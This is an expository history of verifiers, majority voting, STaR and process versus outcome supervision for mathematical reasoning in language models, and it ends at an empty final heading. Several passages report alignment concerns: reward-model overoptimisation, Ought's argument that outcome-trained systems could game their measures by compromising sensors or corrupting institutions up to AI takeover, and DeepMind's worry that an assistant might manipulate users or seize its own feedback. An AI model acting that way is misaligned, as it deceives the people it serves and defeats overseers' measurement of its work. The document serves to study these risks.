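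The verifier does resemble the reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Their reward model was a language model with an added output that gave a single score. They used it mainly for reinforcement learning but also for best-of-N. Heavy optimisation eventually produced summaries that the reward model rated highly and people disliked. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimisation, in which the score from an imperfect scoring model keeps rising while true quality begins to fall. The decline beyond 400 samples looks like another instance.

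WebGPT, by Nakano and colleagues, shared six authors with the verifier paper and used a very similar procedure. Its best system sampled 64 answers and returned the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task. The WebGPT paper also compared using a larger model with drawing more samples at a fixed test-time budget, and found that drawing more samples was usually worthwhile, but only up to a point.

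This shows that OpenAI had a working example of a trained judge and that its mathematics researchers very probably knew about it. Alec Radford, an author of the summarisation paper, gave feedback on the verifier paper. None of this shows that the researchers needed the example. None of the verifier paper's twelve authors was an author of the summarisation paper, and WebGPT appeared after the verifier paper, so the links between these papers are evidence of shared expertise more than of descent.

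They also had a possible source in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020), which studied how to train a value function without interfering with the policy, the part of a reinforcement learning system that chooses actions, by dividing training into separate phases. The verifier paper likewise keeps its generator and value function separate, to stop the generator from overfitting. Someone with that background could have arrived at a token-level verifier without thinking about human preferences. The only precedent the verifier paper cites for learning from people's preferences is a 2020 collaborative storytelling system that ranked possible continuations of a story.

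The training signals also differed. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labelling, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had a program compare each answer with a known one. The summarisation team said they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. The verifier team chose problems whose answers were easy to check, and so avoided the difficulty that oversight research is mainly about.

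Even if the verifier was based on reward models, reward models themselves drew on earlier work. Stiennon and colleagues say their approach came from "learning to rank", a technique for ordering search results. If earlier work deserves credit for the methods that grew out of it, some of the credit for the verifier belongs to people who built search engines.

Later terminology makes the line of descent look more direct than the 2021 paper does. Cobbe and colleagues never call their verifier a reward model. By 2023, Lightman and colleagues were training "outcome-supervised reward models" in the same way, and in his talk Lightman applied the newer name to the 2021 work. *V-STaR* (2024) wrongly states that Cobbe and colleagues used the term themselves. Lambert traces the original definition of an outcome reward model to the 2021 paper. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) covers verifiers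 and reward models in a single section that cites the human-feedback papers.

### The same idea at Peking University and Huawei

The best evidence about whether mathematics needed the human-feedback tradition is *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021), which appeared that September, a month before OpenAI's paper. In it, researchers at Peking University and Huawei also trained a model to choose among its own solutions to word problems.

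They started with mBART, a multilingual language model, and had it write each solution as an equation, such as 25 × 12 / 20, with no explanation in words. The same network generated ten candidate equations and then ranked them. They trained the ranker on the model's own equations, labelled by whether they gave the right number, and on near-misses made by altering correct equations, for example by swapping two terms or changing an operation. They replaced these examples after every epoch so the ranker kept learning from the generator's current mistakes.

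On Math23K, a set of about 23,000 Chinese problems, the system solved 85.4%, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier system and 80.8% for mBART fine-tuned alone. The jointly trained generator reached 83.4% without the ranker, so ranking answers at test time accounted for only about two points of the 4.6-point gain over mBART. The gain was largest on long problems. It was nearly 18 points for equations with five operations, which made up only 3.4% of the problems, and less than one point for equations with one operation.

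Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that Shen and colleagues' "concurrent work" has "many fundamental similarities" to their own. They list three differences: they use solutions in natural language, they show how verification improves with more data, and they keep the generator and verifier separate. They don't list a fourth, which is that they plotted performance against test-time compute, while Shen and colleagues always ranked ten candidates.

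The discoveries were almost certainly independent. Shen and colleagues wrote their paper before OpenAI's existed, and one month was too short for OpenAI to have built its dataset and run its experiments in response. Shen and colleagues cite no work on alignment or learning from human feedback. They present ranking as a practical remedy for small mistakes in an equation, any one of which makes the whole answer wrong. They also mention a 2015 system that trained a scoring function to guide its search for equations, so the general idea was at least six years old in this field.

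OpenAI's paper and the human-feedback tradition both deserve little counterfactual credit for the idea of training a judge to pick among solutions to mathematics problems, because Shen and colleagues did this first and cited no human-feedback work. OpenAI has a stronger claim to credit for applying the idea to large language models that reason in ordinary language. Shen and colleagues did not attempt that, and the closest substitute, WebGPT, came from the human-feedback tradition itself. Without either OpenAI paper, someone would still have had to combine a trained judge with a GPT-3-sized model. The parts already existed and the gain was large, so a delay of several months seems more likely than one of years.

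GSM8K may have been harder to replace. Cobbe and colleagues surveyed the alternatives and found datasets that were small, repetitive, full of errors or without worked solutions in ordinary English. The MATH dataset was larger, but so difficult that the best score at its release was 6.9%, according to Lightman, which made it hard to tell a good method from a bad one. GSM8K gave researchers problems that their models could sometimes solve and answers that a program could check. Other groups could have commissioned a similar dataset, and they would not have needed a theory of oversight to see that it would be useful.

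## Voting, running the code, and training on answers that check out, 2022

OpenAI had trained a second language model on about 750,000 labelled examples to choose among GPT-3's solutions. By the end of 2022, Google had beaten the resulting score on GSM8K without training a second model, by taking a vote among one model's answers. OpenAI and DeepMind ran generated programs on tests and discarded the ones that failed, and a group at Stanford and Google produced training data by checking final answers. The engineering account is strongest if these simple methods would have led to reasoning models on their own.

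### Taking the most common answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, March 2022) introduced majority voting for chains of thought. All eight authors worked in Google's Brain team. They started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples (eight, for arithmetic) and the model imitates their step-by-step style. The usual practice was to always pick the most likely next token, which gives a single solution. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

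On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. OpenAI's best verifier system had scored 55%, but comparing these scores is unfair to verifiers because PaLM was three times the size of the largest GPT-3 and already scored higher than 55% with one solution. Voting also didn't make up for a weak base model. Smaller models gained less, and one with 20 billion parameters went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

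Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had given to that solution. With probabilities adjusted for length, accuracy was 74.1%, against 74.4% for the unweighted vote, because the model rated nearly all its solutions as about equally likely. They concluded that the model could not distinguish its good solutions from its bad ones, and that this was why earlier researchers had trained separate judges. The share of samples that agreed did track accuracy, so it could serve as a rough measure of confidence.

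Three months later, Google applied voting to harder problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The best published score on MATH, a set of competition-style school problems, had been 6.9%. PaLM scored 8.8%, the largest Minerva model scored 33.6%, and the same model with a vote over 64 samples scored 50.3%. Training on the extra mathematical text added about 25 points, and voting added about 17.

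The gain from voting levelled off quickly. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that voting over 64 samples on MATH reached 97% of the accuracy of voting over a very large number, and that 16 samples were enough to reach the same percentage on GSM8K.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem in 20% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 35%, with the rest scattered among many other mistakes. The wrong answer will usually win the vote. The right answer can still win by chance, but the probability is about 8% with 40 samples and 2% with 100, and it keeps falling. More samples only make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which here is wrong. If no wrong answer had appeared in more than 10% of samples, the right answer would have won almost every large vote with the same 20%. Once the vote has settled on each problem, more samples don't change the results.

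Yet if each sample has a 20% chance of being right, ten samples contain at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A program that could recognise a right answer would usually succeed where the vote fails. No such program exists for a mathematics problem whose answer nobody knows, but one often exists for computer code.

### Running the code

OpenAI had checked generated code by running it in 2021, with Codex, a GPT model trained on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. The often-quoted second figure relies on the benchmark's own tests to pick out a correct program, and a user asking for new code wouldn't have those tests.

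The same paper contains a fairer test on APPS, a set of contest-style programming problems, each with three example inputs and outputs that any contestant can see. Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one attempt. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that reproduced the three examples and submitted one of them, it solved 22.8%. Submitting all 1,000 would have solved 25.0%, so filtering on the three examples captured most of the gain from sampling without a trained judge or a vote.

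Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, scaled this up at DeepMind to up to millions of programs per problem. About 99% of the programs failed the example tests. AlphaCode grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted up to ten, starting with one from the largest group. In ten simulated contests with more than 5,000 participants each, it ranked on average in the top 54.3%.

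Taking the largest group first amounts to voting on how programs behave instead of on answers. Li and colleagues explain that programs can be wrong in many ways, whereas correct ones tend to behave alike, which is much the same explanation Google gave for its own method. Both papers date from March 2022, which is fair evidence that somebody would soon have found voting without Wang and colleagues.

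### Finding an answer and recognising it

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) later measured how large the gap can become between finding a correct answer and recognising it. (The first author is Bradley Brown of Stanford and Oxford, not Noam Brown.) The team drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. On 128 problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000.

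They then tried three ways to pick the right sample without an answer key: majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. While coverage climbed by more than 15 points, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Brown and colleagues could often fit coverage after *k* samples as *c* ≈ exp(*a* · *k*^*b*), with *a* and *b* negative. For several models, each tenfold increase in samples raised coverage by a roughly constant amount over a wide range. The researchers suggest that test-time compute may have scaling laws of its own, as training does, though the formula fits some of their results poorly.

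The table sets their result beside the two from earlier years.

| Model and problems | Samples per problem | Method of choosing | Solved by the chosen answer | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, APPS introductory | 1,000 | three example tests | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| Minerva (62 billion parameters), MATH | 256 | majority vote | 43.4% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | vote or reward model | about 41% | 98.4% |

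The right-hand column overstates the models' ability in mathematics, because a sample counts as right if its final answer matches, even by luck. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at problems that Minerva got wrong by majority vote but solved in exactly one of 256 samples, and estimated that about 30% of those successes rested on faulty reasoning. They put the true figure above 68%, rather than at 84.5%. Brown and colleagues read 105 successful solutions from Llama and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them, but these were for the easier GSM8K problems. They also report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on MATH to 57% with 10,000 attempts, and many of those successes must be guesses.

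The gap remains large even after such corrections, which gives the oversight account some support, because a better judge could turn many failures into successes where no program can check the answer. Brown and colleagues observed the plateau with voting and one general-purpose reward model, so a verifier trained for mathematics might not stop at the same point.

Tests are also an imperfect check on whether a program is correct. Li and colleagues examined programs that had passed all the tests in earlier datasets and found that 30% to 60% were wrong. They generated many more tests for their own dataset, which brought the figure down to 4%. In that same dataset, Brown and colleagues found 35 problems out of 122 where the tests rejected solutions listed as correct. Some problems allowed several valid outputs but the tests accepted only one, and some of the automatically generated tests used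 inputs that the problem ruled out. In Brown and colleagues' best-known result, 250 attempts raised an open model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, from 15.9% to 56%, above the best single-attempt system at 43%. But as with Codex's 70.2%, the same tests chose the winning attempt and scored it. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when run twice on the same code.

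In his 2026 lecture slides, Noam Brown treats best-of-N and voting as faster than a long chain of thought but less compute-efficient. None of these methods changes the model, so after 10,000 samples it is as likely to get the next problem right as it was before.

### Training on answers that check out

In mathematics, a program can't check an answer to a new problem, but it can check answers to training problems, where the solution is known. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this to improve the model itself. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with final answers and about ten worked examples, and it repeats the following steps:

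1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for every training question, with the worked examples in its prompt.
2. A program discards every solution whose answer is wrong.
3. For the questions the model missed, it tries again with the correct answer supplied as a hint. Successful attempts join the training data with the hint removed, as if the model had found them unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything that survived, and use the result for the next round.

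Zelikman and colleagues called the third step rationalization. They added it because a model that learns only from its successes gets no signal from problems it can't solve and eventually stops improving.

STaR ran its training loop on GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted to reason and 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly. STaR raised this to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, STaR reached 10.7%, nearly double the 5.8% from direct fine-tuning but a poor score even then. About five months earlier, OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model had scored 20.6% without a verifier, after fine-tuning on human-written solutions. The comparison is rough because STaR used almost no human-written reasoning and the base models differed, but on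 GSM8K scores alone, STaR did not look like the most promising method in 2022.

The paper's analysis has aged better than its scores. Zelikman and colleagues wrote the expected number of correct answers as an objective, *J*, and derived its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network:

∇*J* = Σ E[ **1**(*ŷ* = *y*) · ∇ log *p*(*ŷ*, *r* | *x*) ]

Here *x* is a question, *y* its known answer, *r* the chain of thought the model wrote and *ŷ* the answer it reached. The sum runs over the training questions, and E is an average over the solutions the model might write. The term **1**(*ŷ* = *y*) is a reward that equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer makes the whole product zero, which has the same effect as discarding the solution. The STaR paper therefore describes its method as an approximation to policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which adjusts a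 network along a gradient of this kind. Reinforcement learning on checked answers, as developers practised it in 2024 and 2025, has the same outline.

STaR differs from that outline in a few ways. For each question, it takes the model's single most likely solution, whereas later systems sample several at random. Zelikman and colleagues tried more random sampling, but it produced more right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and training on those made the model worse. In arithmetic, the written steps became nonsensical. STaR also restarts from the original model every round to avoid overfitting.

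Later researchers have kept using the loop. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes its core as generating synthetic reasoning "through sampling and verification" and adapts it to teach models broader reasoning strategies. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main baseline and notes that it often improves accuracy but worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

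### Their reasons, and what they took from the verifiers

The Google papers on voting give no safety reason for the work. Wang and colleagues wanted better accuracy from a method simple enough to use with any model. Their ethics statement warns that models can write false or nonsensical reasoning and calls for more work on factuality and safety, but only for language models in general. Lewkowycz and colleagues name an affordable mathematics tutor as a possible benefit. They list the lack of any automatic way to verify Minerva's answers as a limitation. Oversight research has a similar concern, but they treat it as a shortcoming of the product. The main text of the STaR paper justifies the method by the cost of human-written reasoning. AlphaCode's introduction cites the goal of making programmers more productive.

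Codex is the exception. Jan Leike and Beth Barnes co-wrote the paper, and its section on misalignment reports that Codex writes worse code when the prompt contains subtle bugs, and that this gap grows with model size. OpenAI also trained a companion model to describe what a piece of code does, the one component with a stated safety purpose. The researchers then tried using this model to select answers, choosing the program from which it could best reconstruct the original request. This worked better than choosing at random but worse than the simpler method of taking the program to which Codex had given the highest average probability per token.

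This line of work drew more on the benchmark from OpenAI's mathematics team than on the team's 2021 verifiers. Codex came out three months before the verifiers, so it can't have drawn on them, although seven of the verifier paper's twelve authors had worked on Codex. Both Google papers cite the verifier paper. Wang and colleagues do so mainly as a contrast, calling their own method "far simpler" because it needs no additional training. They had OpenAI's score as a target and its dataset to test on, and they offered a way to do without a learned judge. Zelikman and colleagues cite the paper for GSM8K and as an example of collecting human-written solutions, and their method has no learned judge either.

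STaR names expert iteration, the training loop developed for the game Hex, as an inspiration, and compares its check on the final answer to feedback from the expert. It also discusses a system by Stanislas Polu and colleagues, published the month before, which had already applied expert iteration to formal proofs that a computer can verify. This acknowledgment supports the game-search account because it is evidence that the similarity between AlphaGo Zero's training loop and STaR's was not a coincidence. However, Polu's work suggests that the idea would have reached language models without STaR.

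### How much of the serial paradigm existed by the end of 2022

By then the training half of the serial paradigm existed in outline. Researchers could get models to write chains of thought, and they had thousands of problems with answers a program could check. They had also published a loop that trained a model on its successful reasoning, along with the equation connecting that loop to reinforcement learning. The groups knew one another's work. Wang and colleagues proposed training a model on the answers that won its votes. Zelikman and colleagues proposed using the vote in place of an answer key, so that STaR could learn from questions nobody had answered. Yuhuai Wu co-wrote both STaR and the Minerva paper.

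This supports the engineering account, and so does STaR's dependence on its base model. The first round works only if the model can already solve some problems by reasoning. GPT-2 could not get started even on simple addition, and GPT-J produced usable training data for little more than a quarter of GSM8K. A stronger model would have started with far more to learn from. Minerva was stronger, but it belonged to Google. STaR's experiments used a public model, and a limited budget forced the researchers to cap training on GSM8K.

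A model trained with STaR answered each question once, and nothing in the method encouraged it to use more test-time compute by reasoning for longer. On GSM8K, its solutions had the same number of calculation steps as the human ones a little over half the time, and usually fewer when the numbers differed. Researchers were looking for ways to use less compute when answering. Wang and colleagues hoped that training on voted answers would let a model be accurate "in a single inference run", without a vote. Their papers include many plots of accuracy against the number of samples but none against the length of a single chain of thought.

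## Process supervision at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2022–2023

STaR trained a model on solutions that reached the right answer, even if their reasoning was bad. In April 2022, the month after the STaR paper appeared, the essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" argued that training AI systems on results would also become dangerous as the systems grew more capable. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote it while working at Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant. DeepMind compared process and outcome supervision that November, and OpenAI published a much larger experiment in May 2023. Both teams gave safety reasons for the work, so this is the best-documented case for the oversight account.

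### The argument for judging steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun called a system outcome-based if it learns from how good its final results are, and process-based if it works through steps that people can understand and judge directly.

Stuhlmüller and Byun worried about training on outcomes because nobody can write down a goal such as "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them". Developers therefore train on stand-in measures of whether things seem good. A capable enough system might find it easier to raise the measure by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task, and they thought this could end in an AI takeover. If people reward each step because it makes sense in itself, the system gains much less by manipulating the result.

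Stuhlmüller and Byun also argued that process supervision would make AI more useful. Nobody can collect enough results to train a system to make 30-year forecasts or most policy decisions. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, and Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI on similar grounds.

Ought acknowledged in its essay that the history of machine learning counted against process supervision, since end-to-end training had displaced more structured systems in vision and language. It thought that DeepMind's and OpenAI's tastes and infrastructure favoured outcome-based training, but that impressive results from process feedback might change this. One commenter doubted that developers would resist the pressure to optimise for the final result. Another suggested using scarce human supervision to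 specify the outcome better.

DeepMind and OpenAI tested a narrower idea than Ought's. Ought wanted to divide long tasks into sub-tasks that people could judge independently, whereas the two laboratories had one model write a solution and then judged it line by line. But Ought's work is directly connected to the experiments. Stuhlmüller and Byun credited any new ideas in their essay mainly to Paul Christiano and DeepMind's Jonathan Uesato, who also commented on a draft. Uesato was later the first author of DeepMind's study, which cites the essay as a source of its framing.

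### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model to measure how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. They were particularly interested in reasoning mistakes that led to right answers because a program that checks only answers can't detect them.

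DeepMind's simplest process-based method was to fine-tune the model on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Its simplest outcome-based method was STaR, starting from five worked examples in the prompt. DeepMind also trained two kinds of verifier. The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learned from final answers, as OpenAI's verifier had in 2021. For the process-supervised reward model (PRM), annotators read the model's solutions alongside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, which was either a false statement or a step that someone would have to undo to reach the answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

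Verifiers could choose among finished answers or choose the material for further training. For the training loop, Uesato and colleagues, who had tested the safety argument, borrowed expert iteration from game research, crediting the AlphaGo Zero and Hex papers. In the step-level version, the model proposed 96 possible next steps, the PRM picked one, and the model continued from there until it reached an answer or had written 15 steps. The researchers then trained the model on these solutions.

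The table gives the main results, all with 96 sampled solutions per problem.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Checked final answers (STaR) | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
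| Checked final answers (STaR) | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then checked final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then expert iteration with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then expert iteration with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The type of supervision made little difference to final answers. Without a verifier, the error rates were 22.3% and 23.5%, even though STaR needed only a few tokens of supervision per problem and the human-written solutions provided hundreds.

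Process supervision made more difference to the reasoning than to the final answers. Uesato and colleagues report a reasoning error rate of 3.8% for their best process-based method and 12.4% for the best system trained directly on final answers, which had seen only five human solutions. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on checked answers had an error rate of 3.7% with the same kind of verifier, so training on answers didn't necessarily spoil reasoning the model had already learned. The ratings were also noisy. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

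The least expected result concerned the ORM. Its step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. Most of the improvement in reasoning therefore didn't require anyone to label steps. Using the ORM to choose answers reduced faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4%, and using the PRM reduced it only slightly further, to 3.5%. (The PRM had also started from the ORM's parameters, so it had benefited from outcome labels itself.)

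Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually makes the answer wrong. An assistant trained on user satisfaction might do better by manipulating its users. They discuss at length both this danger and the possibility that a system might take control of its own feedback, but arithmetic problems couldn't test either. They also warn that the written steps may not represent the reasoning inside the network.

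Their results also give the engineering account some support. STaR had solved 10.7% of GSM8K with GPT-J. With DeepMind's larger and better model, it raised single-answer accuracy from 45.7% to 63.6%, and voting raised that to 76.5%. The low scores in the original paper were evidently due largely to the base model. Using the ORM to choose the training solutions raised single-answer accuracy from 63.6% to 68.5%, so a learned reward model was useful in training too.

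### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

In his July 2023 talk, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, Hunter Lightman presented OpenAI's project as an attempt to apply RLHF to each step of reasoning. He said the core aim of his team, MathGen, was to make language models better at solving hard reasoning problems. The project therefore had a clear capability motive besides the alignment reasons in the paper, and it drew openly on earlier research on human feedback.

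Lightman and colleagues used GPT-4's base model and the MATH competition problems. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The filtered dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had. Qualified labellers were hard to find, and Lightman said OpenAI ended up recruiting many graduate students in mathematics and physics and paying them somewhat more than teaching assistants earn.

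To get more from each label, the team mostly showed labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

The PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities. A single doubtful step can therefore lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. The product also penalises length. A hundred steps at 0.98 would score only 0.13, so the same rule would be a poor way to encourage a model to think for longer. Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias against longer solutions, but it hardly mattered on short ones. Scoring by the weakest step gave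 77.6%, compared with 78.2% for the product.

For "Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023), OpenAI researchers sampled 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process reward model (PRM)'s top choice was right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead widened as the number of samples grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more samples, as OpenAI's 2021 verifier had, while the PRM did not. The PRM also picked out a correct solution to a trigonometry problem that GPT-4 solved about once in a thousand attempts. On recent examination questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 samples per problem, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

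The researchers had run short of training problems, so they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into training and kept 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. Other groups later adopted those 500 as a test set, often under the name MATH-500.

Lightman and colleagues did not train the generator by reinforcement learning, which they call the natural next step and say they left out intentionally. All the gains in the paper come from choosing among finished samples, which is parallel test-time compute. The experiment did not make GPT-4 reason better or at greater length, and Lightman told his audience that using the labels to train a model that produces better solutions was still an open question.

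### Why the two studies came out differently

DeepMind found almost no difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision, while OpenAI's verifiers differed by nearly six points. OpenAI had a stronger base model, far more step labels and harder problems. DeepMind used GSM8K, where solutions are short, so learning which step went wrong adds less information. Lightman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the number of labels. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision also gave results similar to those from a large amount of outcome supervision.

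But OpenAI's main comparison was uneven. It trained the ORM on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than the PRM's and with no overlap. The PRM's set consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers, so the 5.8-point gap could partly reflect the choice of solutions. Another problem is that the ORM's training labels came from checking final answers, which rewards solutions that are right by luck.

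The small-scale experiment separates these effects. The researchers took models pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4 and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained three verifiers on identical solutions, one using step labels, one using whether the large PRM accepted every step, and one using whether the final answer was right. The verifier trained on step labels was clearly the best at every amount of data. The one trained on the large PRM's overall verdict beat the one trained on final answers, so part of the gap between step labels and final answers comes from solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest to credit assignment, since outcome labels don't show where a solution went wrong. They consider the large PRM's verdict the fairer outcome baseline but leave readers to decide.

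This is good evidence that step labels help when the number of solutions is fixed, but it doesn't show that they are the best use of money, because a program can check final answers almost for free. Lightman said in his talk that much more outcome data might close the remaining gap.

### What "negative alignment tax" measured

OpenAI claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. The paper's discussion states this without qualification, then adds that nobody knows how far the results extend beyond mathematics. The company's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, qualifies the claim itself with "at least in the math domain".

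OpenAI's experiment measured how often the solution a verifier ranked highest had the right final answer, and process supervision clearly performed better. The claim also requires process supervision to be safer, and for this OpenAI relied on its argument that the method rewards reasoning people endorse. But OpenAI did not reward the generator in this experiment, and the paper does not report how often right answers came from faulty reasoning. DeepMind did measure this, and found that verifiers trained only on final answers achieved most of the improvement.

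The tax also leaves out the cost of the labels. A company deciding whether to adopt process supervision would have weighed six extra points on a mathematics test against the cost of hiring graduate students to read a hundred thousand solutions, and Lightman acknowledged that the cost of human data grows in proportion to the amount. The scores also didn't reflect one advantage of process supervision, which is that a labeller can check the steps of a proof that has no final answer to compare. Ought had this kind of task in mind.

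### Step labels without people

In December 2023, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues at Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions replaced the human labellers with a program in *Math-Shepherd*. To label a step, a model called the completer continues the solution from that point eight times, and the program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. If three do, the step's "soft" label is 3/8. The "hard" label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. The team used hard labels, which were simpler to train on and worked about as well.

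Peiyi Wang and colleagues judged 160 steps from GSM8K themselves and found that 86% of the labels were correct when a large completer generated four continuations per step. More continuations made the hard labels worse, because one successful continuation is enough for a flawed step to be labeled good. If a model recovers from a flawed step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of being labeled good with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight.

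The resulting verifier chose correctly on 44.5% of OpenAI's 500 problems when selecting among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for voting. It also worked as a reward for reinforcement learning. Rewarding each step raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH, with one answer per problem, from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM rewarded only the end of the solution. After that training, however, selecting answers with the verifier alone was less accurate than voting, probably because the model had improved too much for the verifier to judge its solutions well.

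OpenAI's labellers marked a step as good if it was sound, whereas Math-Shepherd rates a step by its chance of leading to the right answer, even if a person would find it odd. AlphaGo's value network estimated the same quantity for Go positions, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues name Monte Carlo tree search as their inspiration. OpenAI's 2021 verifier also estimated it, for every token, but it was trained on only one outcome for most partial solutions, while Math-Shepherd uses eight. Math-Shepherd gives feedback on each step, but without the human endorsement on which the safety argument rested.

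Math-Shepherd also reduces the counterfactual credit due to PRM800K. Peiyi Wang and colleagues report that their automatic labels beat OpenAI's human ones for Llama models on MATH. They attribute this partly to GPT-4 having written the solutions in PRM800K and partly to their own dataset being four times larger. Researchers outside the laboratories with safety motives also had the idea of judging steps. In June 2022, five months before DeepMind's paper, Yifei Li and colleagues published a step-aware verifier that took its labels from a rule for matching intermediate results. DeepMind tried that method and got a final-answer error of 15.9%, compared with 14.1% for the PRM. Step verifiers would therefore probably have arrived within a year without OpenAI's paper, though the paper's striking result and the cost of its labels gave the Math-Shepherd team a clear problem to solve.

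### Searching with a step verifier

A PRM can score a solution before it is finished, so it can guide a search. In beam search, the model writes several possible next steps, then extends the partial solutions that the PRM scores highest. This is tree search applied to language, with the PRM in the role of AlphaGo's value network. In DeepMind's 2022 study, however, choosing after every step worked slightly worse than choosing among finished solutions.

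*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, by Snell, Lee and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, studied when such a search is worthwhile. It was published in August 2024, a month before o1's release. The team first tried PRM800K on Google's PaLM 2, but even best-of-N easily exploited the resulting verifier's mistakes, so they switched to Math-Shepherd's method.

Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to revise its own answers one after another, which is a form of serial test-time compute. They found that the method and settings most likely to give a right answer within a fixed budget depended on the question's difficulty. Revising tended to work on easier questions, where a first attempt is usually close, while harder questions needed fresh attempts or a search. They sorted questions into five difficulty levels and picked the best strategy for each. With revisions, this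 beat best-of-N while using a quarter of the compute, and with PRM search it nearly did so at some budgets. These figures exclude the 2,048 samples per question used to judge difficulty.

They then compared the smaller model with one about 14 times larger. A larger model takes more compute to train and to generate each token, so a developer who chooses the smaller one can use the difference for longer computation per answer. The fewer questions the model will answer, the more compute is available for each. When there were few questions, the smaller model often did better on the easy and intermediate ones. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute helped very little, and the larger model was better. By then, academic researchers could describe the trade-off between training and test-time compute for language models in some detail, as Jones had for Hex.

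### Process reward models in 2025 and 2026

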